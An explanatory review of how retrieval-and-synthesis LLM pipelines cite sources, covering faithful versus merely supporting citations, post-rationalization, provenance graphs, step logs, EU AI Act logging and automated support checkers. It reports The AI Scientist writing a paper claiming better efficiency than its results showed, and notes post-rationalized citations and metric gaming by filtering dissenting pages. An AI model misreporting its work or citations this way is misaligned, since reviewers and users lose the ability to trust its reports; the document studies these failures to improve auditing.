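# Faithfulness and verifiability of explanations from LLM systems that retrieve and synthesize sources

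## How these pipelines work and what a faithful explanation is

Many AI systems now search the web or a collection of documents before answering a question. A large language model (LLM), a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text of its own, then writes an answer from the results, usually with citations. The technique's common name, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). That paper combined two stores of knowledge: parametric memory, which is what the model knows from training, and a document index outside the model, which people can read, correct and replace with a newer one. A finished sentence doesn't show which store it came from, and this causes much of the difficulty in explaining these systems.

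Newer products, often called "deep research", run many searches for one question and return a long report. Both these and simpler products are retrieval-and-synthesis pipelines, which search for documents, process them in steps and have a language model write an answer from them. An operator is one such step, with a defined input and output. Most of these pipelines also give some explanation of how they arrived at the answer. The explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer.

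### From question to cited answer

Take an invented case. A user asks when the lighthouse at Carrow Head changed from oil to electric light. The *search* operator turns the question into queries and brings back forty web pages. *Filter* drops the pages that look irrelevant from their titles and snippets. *Rank* orders the remainder and keeps the best three. *Extract* pulls the useful lines out of each page, and *merge* puts the extracts together, removing duplicates and, in a careful system, flagging disagreements. *Write* passes the question and the extracts to the language model, which here receives three passages:

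| Passage | Origin | Text |
|---|---|---|
| A | County history site | "Carrow Head lighthouse burned oil until 1931, when engineers fitted an electric lamp." |
| B | Visitor guide | "Electrified in 1931, Carrow Head lighthouse opens to visitors from May to September." |
| C | Local newspaper | "The storm of 1931 tore the roof off the keeper's cottage at Carrow Head." |

The model writes, "Carrow Head lighthouse changed from oil to electric light in 1931," and cites Passage A. Passage A supports the whole sentence. Passage B supports the date but does not mention oil. Passage C contains the right place and year but provides no evidence about the lamp.

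Real systems follow this outline with variations. The one in *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) takes the top results from Bing, has an LLM choose among them by title and snippet, visits the chosen pages, and has an LLM extract evidence and reject useless pages. For each page it keeps, it stores both original passages and a short summary. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a pipeline that labels every extract with an identifier computed from the page's web address. The writing model later turns these identifiers into a bibliography. The identifier links each extract to its page, but the link from extract to sentence still depends on the writing model, which picks the identifier to cite.

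Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a product in which a lead agent plans the work and sends out subagents to search in parallel. Once the system has enough material, it writes the report and only then passes it, along with the documents, to a separate "CitationAgent", which finds where citations should go.

Pipelines discard many of the sources they find. *MuninAI* (2026), which presents a research system that groups can host themselves, reports that the system reads 25 to 30 of about 100 candidate papers in full. If the filter wrongly rejects a paper, the loss is "silent and unrecoverable", because the answer never reaches the final document. In the lighthouse case, a page from the harbour authority's archive might date the electric lamp to 1934. If the filter dropped that page, the cited sentence would give a reader no reason to suspect that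 it existed.

### Three explanations of one answer

A single response can carry three kinds of explanation, as OpenAI's (2025) developer guide to its deep research interface shows. The first is citations, which arrive as annotations, each with a source's title, its URL and the exact span of characters the citation applies to. The second is summaries of the model's reasoning as it worked through sub-questions. The third is a list of the steps taken, including each search query, its status and any code the model ran. ChatGPT users get a simpler version, which OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* describes as a sidebar with a summary of the steps and sources.

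In the lighthouse example, the citation ties one sentence to Passage A. The stated reasoning might be, "Two sources agree on 1931, and the county history is the more authoritative." The summary of steps might be, "Ran two searches, read three pages." Each of these can be wrong while the others are right. For example, if ordinary software records the searches as they happen, the summary of steps may be completely accurate, while the stated reasoning, which the model writes, may have nothing to do with why the system chose 1931.

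A summary can also mislead even when every item in it is true. *MuninAI* gives the example of a document that cites 100 sources when the system had only the abstracts for 70 of them. Describing the document as "synthesised from 100 sources" overstates the work, and readers cannot tell which citations deserve weight.

### What makes a citation faithful

A cited source supports a claim if the claim follows from what the source says. Some papers call this citation correctness. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a test in which human annotators judge whether an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s", where P is a passage and s is a statement. The statement must first make sense on its own. "He was 25 years old" does not, until someone specifies that it refers to George Harrison when the album *Wonderwall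 Music* was released. A passage with Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date then supports it, even though the reader has to do the subtraction. Many later studies use automated entailment checks instead of human judgement. Both methods consider only the statement and the passage, so how the statement was produced does not affect the result.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, added the missing part. Let *A* be the set of documents the system retrieved, *s* a statement in the answer, and *a* the document it cites. The citation (*s*, *a*) is faithful if:

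- *a* belongs to *A*;
- *a* supports *s*;
- *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

In *Advancing ESG Intelligence*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have since adopted the definition for a sustainable-finance agent, calling its three conditions existence, support and causality. Support is therefore necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

The causal condition is the hard one to define. Wallat and colleagues admit that their definition is somewhat abstract, but they derive more concrete requirements from it. If someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach it another way, such as from different evidence or its own memory. Adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation if the answer stays the same. Breaking one of these requirements is evidence against a citation's faithfulness, but meeting them all does not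 prove that the citation is faithful.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a system asked "What is the capital of Germany?" It retrieves two documents, one stating that the capital of Germany is Berlin and the other praising Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first. It may have taken the answer from that document. Or it may have answered from memory, or for some other reason, and then attached the document because it seemed to fit, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The output is the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell them apart by comparing the answer with the document. Post-rationalization is visible only when the model attaches a source that doesn't support the answer, such as the nightlife page, cited because it contains the word "Berlin".

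The problem also occurs outside toy examples. Wallat and colleagues found signs of it when they planted the words of an answer in other documents, and *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) estimates that it affects about one in seven citations on Wikipedia-based questions.

A citation can also fail in the opposite way. Suppose the model had taken "1931" from the storm report and cited Passage C. The citation would correctly identify what influenced the answer, but the passage would provide no evidence for that answer. The citation would also be unfaithful under the three-part definition, which requires both support and causation.

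### Plausible, faithful, true

The distinction between convincing and accurate explanations predates AI answers with citations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying explanation is the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

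Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Showing that users do better with explanations than without them does not establish faithfulness either. For example, a system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, but they would learn nothing about how the model decides.

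Any explanation loses some information by simplifying the process it describes, so Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given use. That degree is still difficult to measure. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still assess faithfulness only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

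Researchers use "faithfulness" in different senses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that work on hallucination (a model's fabrication of facts) often uses it to mean agreement between the output and the user's input. Work on RAG often uses it to mean that the retrieved sources support the output, so a high "faithfulness score" may measure only support.

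The lighthouse answer can satisfy all three of Wallat and colleagues' conditions and still be false, if the county historian misread a ledger and the electric lamp really came in 1934. For this reason, Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of sources to other measures and avoid judging whether a statement is factual.

### Whether support is enough

If the model produced the date 1931 from its training and attached Passage A afterwards, the citation misrepresents how the answer was produced. Passage A is still a county history that contains the date, so a reader who opens it has decent evidence for the claim. Researchers disagree about how much the misrepresentation matters.

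Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and that its faithfulness is "largely irrelevant". They use the example of a maze. If an AI states only that a path through exists, a person has to trust it or solve the maze from scratch. If the AI highlights the path, anyone can check it quickly, however the AI found it. They also tabulated 29 results from experiments on AI advice. In the five where the explanation allowed checking, people and AI together outperformed either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain, and in three the gain also appeared without the explanations. Fok and Weld sorted the results themselves, so the table illustrates their theory more than it tests it. Still, one of the few kinds of explanation they credit with allowing verification is a span of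 text from a trusted source, which a good citation supplies.

There is also a practical argument for adding citations after the answer is written. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared models that cite while writing with models that draft an answer and add citations later. On ALCE, a question-answering dataset, the advanced method for citing afterwards included 75% of the reference citations and scored 42% on citation correctness, against 37% and 21% for citing while writing. On FEVER, a claim-verification dataset, citing while writing was more correct (94% against 75%) but included only 27% of the reference citations, against 74% for citing afterwards. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards as the first choice for high-stakes work. Nearly all their methods ran on a small model with 8 billion parameters, so the percentages are a poor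 guide to current systems.

None of their metrics measures whether a source influenced the answer. Wallat and colleagues do consider this, and they class citations added afterwards, the approach with the best coverage, as unfaithful by design. Anthropic's citation agent is a milder case because it works with documents from the research itself. Its citations may well point to text that shaped the report, but the citations alone cannot establish that they do.

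Some researchers also want citations to reflect how the model produced its answer. Wallat and colleagues are concerned with law and medicine, where documents are complex and readers may be unable to check whether a source supports an answer. They propose that a model answering from parametric memory should cite itself or omit the citation. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes sources that corroborate an output from sources that contributed to it. The paper mainly considers contributions from training data, but its argument also applies to retrieved sources. A corroborating source does little to explain why the model produced an output, or to help correct the model when the output is wrong. A tool that drafts legal documents needs corroborating sources for checking the draft against local law and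 contributing sources for tracing the documents whose concepts it borrowed.

Post-rationalization also biases the selection of evidence. A model that starts from 1931 and looks for a match will choose Passage A whether or not the harbour archive gives 1934. On the open web, it can find a page that matches almost any claim. A post-rationalized citation carries very little information about the balance of evidence, less than a citation from a system that weighed the passages before choosing a date.

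For a reader who opens Passage A and checks the sentence against it, it is enough that the passage supports the sentence. But few people check every sentence of a long report, and they rely on the process that produced the sentences they skip. An engineer who has to find out why an answer was wrong also relies on that process. Fok and Weld limit their thesis to individual decisions and grant that faithful explanations may help with debugging and with predicting how well a system will generalize.

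### Verifiable and controllable

An output is verifiable if an outsider can check both the output and how it was produced. It is controllable if changing a step or a source changes the output as intended. The 2020 paper that named RAG suggested it could offer both, because people could inspect and revise the knowledge the model had accessed. Current products have features of both kinds. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, users can edit the research plan, restrict the search to particular sites and interrupt a run. Afterwards, they can check the citations, the sources used and an activity history.

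*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) uses "verifiable" in a narrower, technical sense. Provenance usually means the record of where a piece of output came from and how it was processed. In that paper it means a subset of the source text, which is verifiable if the same model gives the same answer from the subset alone. About half of the subsets that LLMs proposed failed this test. Passing it does not show that the subset caused the answer, because Passage A would pass even if the model could have answered without any passage.

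An answer can be verifiable without being controllable. Suppose the lighthouse system saved every query and page, and an outsider confirms that Passage A supports the sentence. Later, the county site and the visitor guide both correct their date to 1934, and someone reruns the pipeline. If the model took the date from parametric memory, the answer may still be 1931. Even a model that does rely on its sources can vary in ways nobody intended. Anthropic reports that its agents behave differently between runs with identical prompts.

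A system can also be controllable without being verifiable. Suppose a user restricts the search to the harbour authority's site, and the answer changes to 1934, as intended. If the system keeps no copy of what it read and the authority later takes the page down, no outsider can check where 1934 came from.

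## What provenance records and step logs capture

A simpler version of this problem arose in databases long before language models. Suppose a heritage agency has one table of lighthouses and another of repairs, and a query joins them to list every lighthouse that got electric light before 1940. Each row of the result comes from one row in each table. The database can identify those source rows, called the result's lineage, because the query defines exactly how inputs become outputs. If a repair date turns out to be wrong, lineage can be used to find every result that depends on it.

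Scientists need similar records for workflows, the chains of programs that turn raw data into tables and figures. A useful record lists the program, version, settings and input files behind each output, so that others can reproduce it. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENTTRAILS* that provenance tools for scientific workflows assume that someone defined the workflow explicitly or ran it in a controlled environment. An AI agent, a language model that works in a loop and chooses its own next step, usually leaves only a chronological log.

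In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published PROV, a general vocabulary for provenance records. It has three basic elements:

- An *entity* is a thing with a history, such as a web page, a passage or a sentence.
- An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities.
- An *agent* is a person, organisation or program that bears responsibility for an activity.

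In the lighthouse case, Passage A is an entity, and *write* is an activity that used Passage A and generated the sentence. The company that runs the pipeline is an agent, a term that has a broader meaning here than in "AI agent".

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing what AI agents do and builds its own scheme on PROV. The scheme had to add two relations, support and contradiction, because PROV describes how things came about and does not compare their contents. A PROV record can correctly show that *write* used Passage C, even though Passage C provides no evidence about the lamp.

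### When a step is a language model call

Research systems such as LOTUS, Palimpzest and DocETL add language models to database-style pipelines through semantic operators. These are steps such as filtering, joining or summarizing in which a language model follows an instruction in ordinary language, for example "keep the pages that discuss the lamp". When written out, a semantic filter looks much like the database's test for "before 1940", and software can log both in the same way.

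The resulting records differ in how much a reader can verify from them. Anyone can look at a row and confirm that 1931 comes before 1940, but the judgment that a page "discusses the lamp" depends on the model, its version and the wording of the instruction. A semantic filter still preserves lineage, since each page it returns is one of its input pages. A summary or a written answer is new text, and nothing in the operator's definition ties a particular sentence to a particular passage. The software can guarantee only that the sentence came from some part of the prompt or from the model itself.

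In *TrajectoryDB*, a design proposal for a database of agent runs, Zheng and Yang (2027) argue that every semantic judgement should be stored with the text the model judged, the records behind the judgement, the model and the criterion. If a source page changes or someone replaces the model, the system can then find the judgements that need redoing.

In long runs, agents often make room in a model's input by replacing earlier messages with summaries, so a later call may not receive the full history. If an agent ignores an instruction from the start of the session, a summary may have left it out. To check, an engineer needs the messages from before the summary and the exact text the model received afterwards.

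### What a log entry needs

An operator log is the record of each step's inputs, outputs, settings and time. Among the details that Zheng and Yang would keep are the model, the versions of its tools, the temperature (a setting that controls randomness), the random seed, token counts, delays, retries and errors. A retrieval-and-synthesis pipeline also needs saved copies of its sources, since web pages change, and a pointer from each step to the steps that fed it. For the lighthouse answer, the entry for *write* might look like this:

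| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Run and step | Run 118, step 6 (*write*) |
| Input from | Step 5 (*merge*) |
| Start and end | 14:02:31 to 14:02:38, 3 December 2026 |
| Model | Name and exact version |
| Instructions | Full text of the prompt, template version 12 |
| Settings | Temperature 0, seed 7 |
| Inputs | The question and Passages A, B and C, each with its web address, time of retrieval and saved copy |
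| Output | "Carrow Head lighthouse changed from oil to electric light in 1931," citing Passage A |
| Tokens | 412 in, 24 out |
| Retries and errors | None |

The entry for *filter* may be even more valuable. It should list all forty pages, which ones the operator rejected, and the titles and snippets the operator used to decide. If the harbour authority's archive is among the rejects, a reader can then find the page that dates the lamp to 1934. Many logs would leave out the rejected pages, because it is tempting to save only those that pass the filter.

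### From flat logs to graphs

A flat log lists events in order. In a long run, neighbouring entries may be unrelated, and a page from step 9 may matter at step 140. To check one sentence, a reader has to piece together its history by hand. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish logs, which record what happened, from execution graphs, which also connect each step to the things it depended on. A claim-support graph links each claim to the evidence for or against it.

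AgentTrails, the system that Wu and colleagues built, constructs an execution graph from an ordinary log. It begins with exact matches. From each output the software extracts identifying strings, such as file names, web addresses and storage numbers. If a later call has one of these strings among its arguments, the software draws a link. In their notation, an item *e* from call *j* feeds call *i* if

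*K*(*e*) ∩ refs(args of *i*) ≠ ∅ and *j* < *i*,

where *K*(*e*) is the set of strings that identify the item. The system then looks for weaker signs, such as a value or search term that appears in an earlier response and a later argument, and stores these as candidates. Finally, a language model proposes corrections to the graph, and the software accepts only those that respect the order of events and the graph's format. The three kinds of link stay separate, so a reader can tell an exact match from a guess.

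In the lighthouse run, *extract* opens a web address that *search* returned, so the two steps can be linked exactly. Linking a passage to a sentence is harder because all three passages contain "1931", and matching on that value would give three candidates with no way to choose between them.

Wu and colleagues demonstrate the system on a physics problem about a hypothetical hydrogen atom. The graph shows several constants used in one calculation, whose result is then used in two others. Calculations like these suit the method because each tool call has explicit inputs and outputs. To test the links more generally, they annotated 10 runs by hand, marking 234 correct links in total. They call the early results promising but give no accuracy figures.

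### LEDGER's layers

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) runs alongside an unmodified coding agent and builds a graph that a reviewer can follow from a claim they want to check back to the work behind it. The prototype works with OpenAI's Codex, which can send signals that trigger outside software at set moments, such as before and after a tool call. LEDGER saves these signals and also copies the session transcript, because the signals can miss events.

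The bottom layer consists of trace records. Ordinary software parses the transcript into messages, tool calls, results and other events, and links each record to its original line. It records a gap for any line it does not recognise. No model interprets anything at this level, so parsing the same transcript again gives the same records.

A second AI agent, the tracer, reads the trace records and builds all the layers above them. It groups the records into evidence nodes, each a unit of work that a person can inspect, such as a command and its output. Files, plots and tables get their own nodes. The tracer then groups evidence nodes into workflow nodes, which represent phases such as planning, inspecting, validating or making a claim. It also adds links of six types: *frames*, *uses*, *produces*, *informs*, *checked_by* and *supports*.

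A *supports* link in the graph between a table and a conclusion is one model's interpretation of another model's work. Kim and colleagues write that the tracer's choices "can be incomplete, unstable, or wrong", and their dashboard keeps the trace records next to the graph so that reviewers can check one against the other. A reviewer who looks only at the graph is relying on another explanation whose faithfulness nobody has measured.

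The evidence for LEDGER is two case studies. In one, an agent analysed hourly air-quality data. Its first script failed because an optional package was missing, and the graph linked this failure to the later patches, the successful rerun and the checks on the final tables and plot. In the other, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The agent checked how similar functions handle missing nodes only after its first version had passed its tests, and it then added a safeguard and another test. The agent's final message reported one passing test run, while the trace recorded which test covered which behaviour.

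The second case is a good example of how a record can show how much support a claim has. But Kim and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers catch more errors with LEDGER, how often its links are correct, or whether the tracer would produce the same graph if run again. Neither task involved writing an answer from web sources. A reviewer can recompute a daily pollution peak from the data, but the lighthouse date depends on a sentence in a local history.

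Provenance graphs can also be used to generate explanations. De Silva describes a system that stores a workflow's history in a graph and pairs prepared questions with database queries that answer them. A language model then runs these queries to explain what the workflow did. This is safer than asking the model to recall its own steps, although the model still chooses the content and wording of the explanation.

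### Four measures of auditability

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), a position paper without experiments, proposes four measures of the quality of a provenance graph. Its main example is The AI Scientist, an automated research system from Sakana AI. In one project, the system was meant to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network. Its method improved accuracy but needed 23% more computation and 18% more time, and the system still wrote a paper that claimed better training efficiency. Outside evaluators spent hours in the code and logs working out what had happened. Rasheed and colleagues conclude that a reviewer should be able to verify claims with far less effort than it took to produce them, using only the output, a provenance graph and the cited sources.

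Their graph contains sources, reasoning steps and claims. The measures are:

- **Provenance coverage** is the share of claims with a complete path back to sources.
- **Provenance soundness** is the share of citations whose source supports the claim. For each pair of a claim *c* and a cited source *s*, an entailment check gives a score *v*(*c*, *s*) between 0 and 1, and the citation counts as sound if the score exceeds a threshold that depends on the field.
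- **Contradiction transparency** is the number of contradictions between sources that the system reports, divided by the number that exist.
- **Audit effort** is the average time, in minutes, that an expert needs to verify a claim.

Suppose the lighthouse system writes a longer answer with four claims. It dates the electric lamp to 1931, citing all three passages. It gives the opening months, citing Passage B, and mentions the storm damage, citing Passage C. It also says the light is visible for twenty miles, but cites nothing. Three of the four claims have citations, so coverage is 3/4, or 0.75. Two of the five citations are unsound because Passages B and C do not support the whole of the first claim, about the change from oil, so soundness is 3/5, or 0.6. If the harbour archive's page is among the sources, it contradicts both A and B. The answer mentions neither contradiction, so transparency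 is 0/2, or 0. If an expert needs two, one, one and eight minutes to check the four claims, audit effort is the mean, three minutes.

The transparency score depends heavily on which sources count. Rasheed and colleagues count everything the agent retrieved, which would include a page that the filter dropped. An evaluator who counted only the passages that reached the model would find no contradictions, and the score would be undefined (zero divided by zero). A system could then avoid a bad score by filtering out dissenting pages early. Even with the broader definition, someone has to find the contradictions independently, which is a lot of work when a run retrieves hundreds of pages.

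Rasheed and colleagues also suggest estimating audit effort automatically by counting the steps and sources behind a claim. This is easy to do, but one dense court judgment can take longer to check than five short news stories.

The paper's worked example compares an opaque system with a transparent one on a question about retrieval. The opaque system scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and zero for transparency, while the transparent one scores 1.0 on all three. These figures are illustrations of the formulas, not measurements. The paper gives two explanations for the 0.25. According to a caption, one of four citations is valid, which fits the definition of soundness. The main text says instead that one of four claims is traceable, but the example has only three claims, and traceability belongs to coverage.

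A post-rationalized answer could get full marks on all four measures. The model could produce 1931 from memory and then write a graph that links Passage A to the claim through a plausible reasoning step. The measures assess how easily a reader can verify the answer, not whether the model used the source to produce it.

### Are graphs worth the cost?

Rasheed and colleagues respond to the objection that graphs cost too much to maintain by citing two systems, Knowledge Graph of Thoughts and HippoRAG. Graphs improved model performance in both, and lowered cost in the first. But those graphs store knowledge that a system uses for its task, rather than linking finished claims to evidence for an auditor, so these results are little evidence of what such links would cost.

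Rasheed and colleagues add that automated checks on a graph take milliseconds per claim. That is plausible for following existing links, but creating them takes more work, because a person or a model has to judge whether each cited source supports its claim. A report with 200 claims and two citations per claim needs 400 such judgements. A better argument for graphs is that manual checking also takes a lot of work, as the AI Scientist case illustrates. Nobody in this debate offers a measured comparison of the two, but whether a graph is worth building probably depends on how many people will check the report and how serious a mistake would be.

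Other practitioners argue that timestamped logs are enough. Rasheed and colleagues respond that logs record actions and outputs but don't show how evidence supports a claim or why the agent made a choice. They are right about support, because a flat log may contain both Passage A and the sentence without linking them, so the reader has to match them.

The case for provenance graphs is weaker when the question is why a model made a claim. The graph's reasoning steps contain the inference the model wrote down, which may not be the inference that produced the claim. A graph makes a run much easier to search, but it reveals no more than the log does about what happened inside a model call. Checking whether the graph is right also requires the log.

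Rasheed and colleagues argue that larger models will not make provenance records unnecessary, because readers need to know which source supports a claim even when the claim is true. This seems correct. They are less persuasive when they argue that checking while the system writes saves more time than it takes, because they give no timings.

### What happens inside the model call

The log entry for the *write* step records three input passages and one output sentence. The entry would be the same whether the model took the date from Passage A, another passage or parametric memory.

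More detailed logging would not help, because software can directly record only some of the links in a provenance graph. Wang and colleagues distinguish these from links that someone must infer afterwards and links for which the only source is the model's own statement.

| Link | Lighthouse example | How anyone knows |
|---|---|---|
| Use | *Write* received Passage A | Software recorded it |
| Generation | *Write* produced the sentence | Software recorded it |
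| Support | Passage A supports the sentence | A person or model compared the two |
| Dependence | Without Passage A, the sentence would have been different | Someone tested it, for example by rerunning the step without the passage |
| Citation | The model attached Passage A to the sentence | The model declared it |

A citation is faithful only if the output depended on the cited source, and testing that means asking what would have happened under different conditions. A log records only the run that took place, so it cannot establish dependence by itself. Similarly, a log can prove that the model wrote "the county history is the more authoritative", but not that this consideration affected its decision. Nor can a log establish that one agent in a team was responsible for a mistake. It may show that a subagent sent a misleading message, but the final report might have been the same without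 that message.

Wang and colleagues recommend that designers of auditable agents log steps rather than individual tokens, even when resources allow the finer detail. The remaining resources should instead go toward making it possible to rerun steps under changed conditions and establishing a consistent procedure for judging support.

Logs can still rule out a passage's influence on a call if the passage never entered the model's input, in full or through a summary. A citation to a page that the system never retrieved is therefore unfaithful, even if the page supports the claim. Some operators allow stronger conclusions. If *extract* has to copy passages word for word, software can find each one in the original page, which restores something close to a database row's lineage, although the reason for choosing those passages remains unknown.

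Step logs have other uses, such as finding the step where a run went wrong. All of these uses depend on the log being accurate. None of the descriptions of tracing and provenance systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed mentions protection against later tampering.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that it classifies as high-risk to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. Companies and public bodies that use such a system must keep its logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP.

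The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the safety laws listed in Annex I. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

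One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems has appeared. That standard covers quality management, so companies still have no finished European standard for logging.

Most general research assistants are unlikely to count as high-risk merely because they search and cite. Some specialised ones will, since Annex III includes systems that help courts research and interpret facts and law. Even for these, Article 12 largely leaves open what the logs must contain. It sets a detailed minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Logs for those systems must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

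*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors will not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. It argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, which these logs do not capture. It is unclear whether regulators will agree. Article 12 does not mention links between claims and sources, so a court's research tool could plausibly meet its general wording with a step log that leaves judges to work out which passage supports which sentence.

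## Automated checks that a source supports a claim

Because checking every citation in a long report by hand takes so much work, researchers and developers often leave it to software. The standard checker works in four steps:

1. It splits the answer into claims that it can judge one at a time.
2. It finds the source cited for each claim and, if the source is long, the relevant passage.
3. It judges whether the claim follows from the passage. This is the entailment check.
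4. It combines the judgements into scores for the whole answer.

Splitting a sentence into separate statements helps because a sentence can be partly right. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ispas, Simon and colleagues, 2025) splits the answer "Albert Einstein was born in Barcelona Spain, 1879" into statements about the country, the city and the year. If the source gives 1879 but places the birth in Germany, only the statement about the year passes.

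The second step can fail because language models sometimes invent references, which leaves no source to judge. The tool in *CiteCheck* (2026) looks up each reference in outside scholarly sources and compares the details. It can catch a real identifier attached to the wrong paper, but it does not test whether the paper supports the claim.

### Scoring a four-claim answer

Citation precision, like provenance soundness, is the share of citations that support their claim. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that their cited sources support. Take the earlier four-claim lighthouse answer, slightly changed:

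| Claim | Cited passage | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse changed from oil to electric light in 1931 | A | Full |
| (same claim) | B | Partial: no mention of oil |
| It opens to visitors from May to September | B | Full |
| The storm of 1931 destroyed the keeper's cottage | C | Partial: it took only the roof |
| The light is visible for twenty miles | None | None |

The scores depend on what partial support is worth. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, give it half a point. (TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, is a long-running series of evaluations of search systems.) They also judge only the first citation of each sentence, because they could not afford to have people read up to 20. If each claim gets credit for its best citation, the results are:

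| Way of counting | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Only full support counts | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Partial support counts half | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2.5/4 = 0.63 |
| Partial support counts half, first citations only | 2.5/3 = 0.83 | 2.5/4 = 0.63 |

The uncited claim about twenty miles lowers recall but does not affect precision. The weak second citation for the first claim lowers precision if the checker evaluates it.

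### Agreement with human labels

The cheapest checkers are small entailment classifiers, which only judge whether a source supports a claim. *MiniCheck* (2024) trained a model with 770 million parameters on artificial errors that GPT-4 helped to write. The model matched GPT-4's accuracy at 1/400 of the cost. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared the model with GPT-4o on claims from biographies.

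A language-model judge is a general model given the claim, the passage and instructions. For *CITECHECK*, a Chinese dataset unrelated to the reference checker, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested several such judges on statements from a working RAG system. In the *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), the organisers report using GPT-5 Mini to fill in 7,961 of about 25,000 support labels. *Peerify* (2026) compares automated labels with human ones for claims in peer reviews.

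Multi-step checkers also gather the evidence. *RefVerifier* (2026) retrieves the papers that a manuscript cites, finds relevant passages and gives a verdict. The whole process takes a median of 11 minutes. *GANDR* (2026) splits AI-written legal answers into claims and assigns each claim one of four verdicts.

| Checker | Human labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck classifier | About 3,000 claims from biographies (*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*) | 83.1% |
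| GPT-4o | The same claims | 84.3% |
| GPT-4o | 1,000 statements, half of them unsupported (Xu and colleagues) | 83.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained for the task | The same statements | 90.6% |
| GPT-4o | 6,742 sentence-passage pairs, three labels (Thakur and colleagues) | 56% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 1,000 pairs (*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*) | Precision 0.815, recall 0.814 |
| Automated labels | 300 claims, three labels (*Peerify*) | 90.3%, κ = 0.87 |
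| Multi-step checker | Real manuscripts (*RefVerifier*) | 71% |
| Multi-step checker | 131 legal claims, four labels (*GANDR*) | 45.8%, κ = 0.275 |

Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement after correcting for chance. It is defined as κ = (*p* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and 1 means it is perfect.

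The rows are not directly comparable, because choosing among four labels is harder than choosing between two. The legal checker often matched people's judgment that a claim lacked full support but gave a different verdict from theirs. Its result is still poor, because the two law-trained annotators agreed on 88.5% of claims, and the 131 test claims were ones on which they agreed, presumably the easier ones.

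Overall accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. In the test by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o accepted 96.2% of supported statements but rejected only 71.6% of unsupported ones. DeepSeek-v3 rejected only 39.4% of unsupported statements. About 9% of the RAG system's original statements were unsupported, or 90 in a batch of 1,000. GPT-4o would catch 64 of those 90 and wrongly flag about 35 supported statements. The specially trained Llama model, judging by its results on a separate development set, would catch 82 but wrongly flag about 76. Which model is better depends on who has to review the flagged statements.

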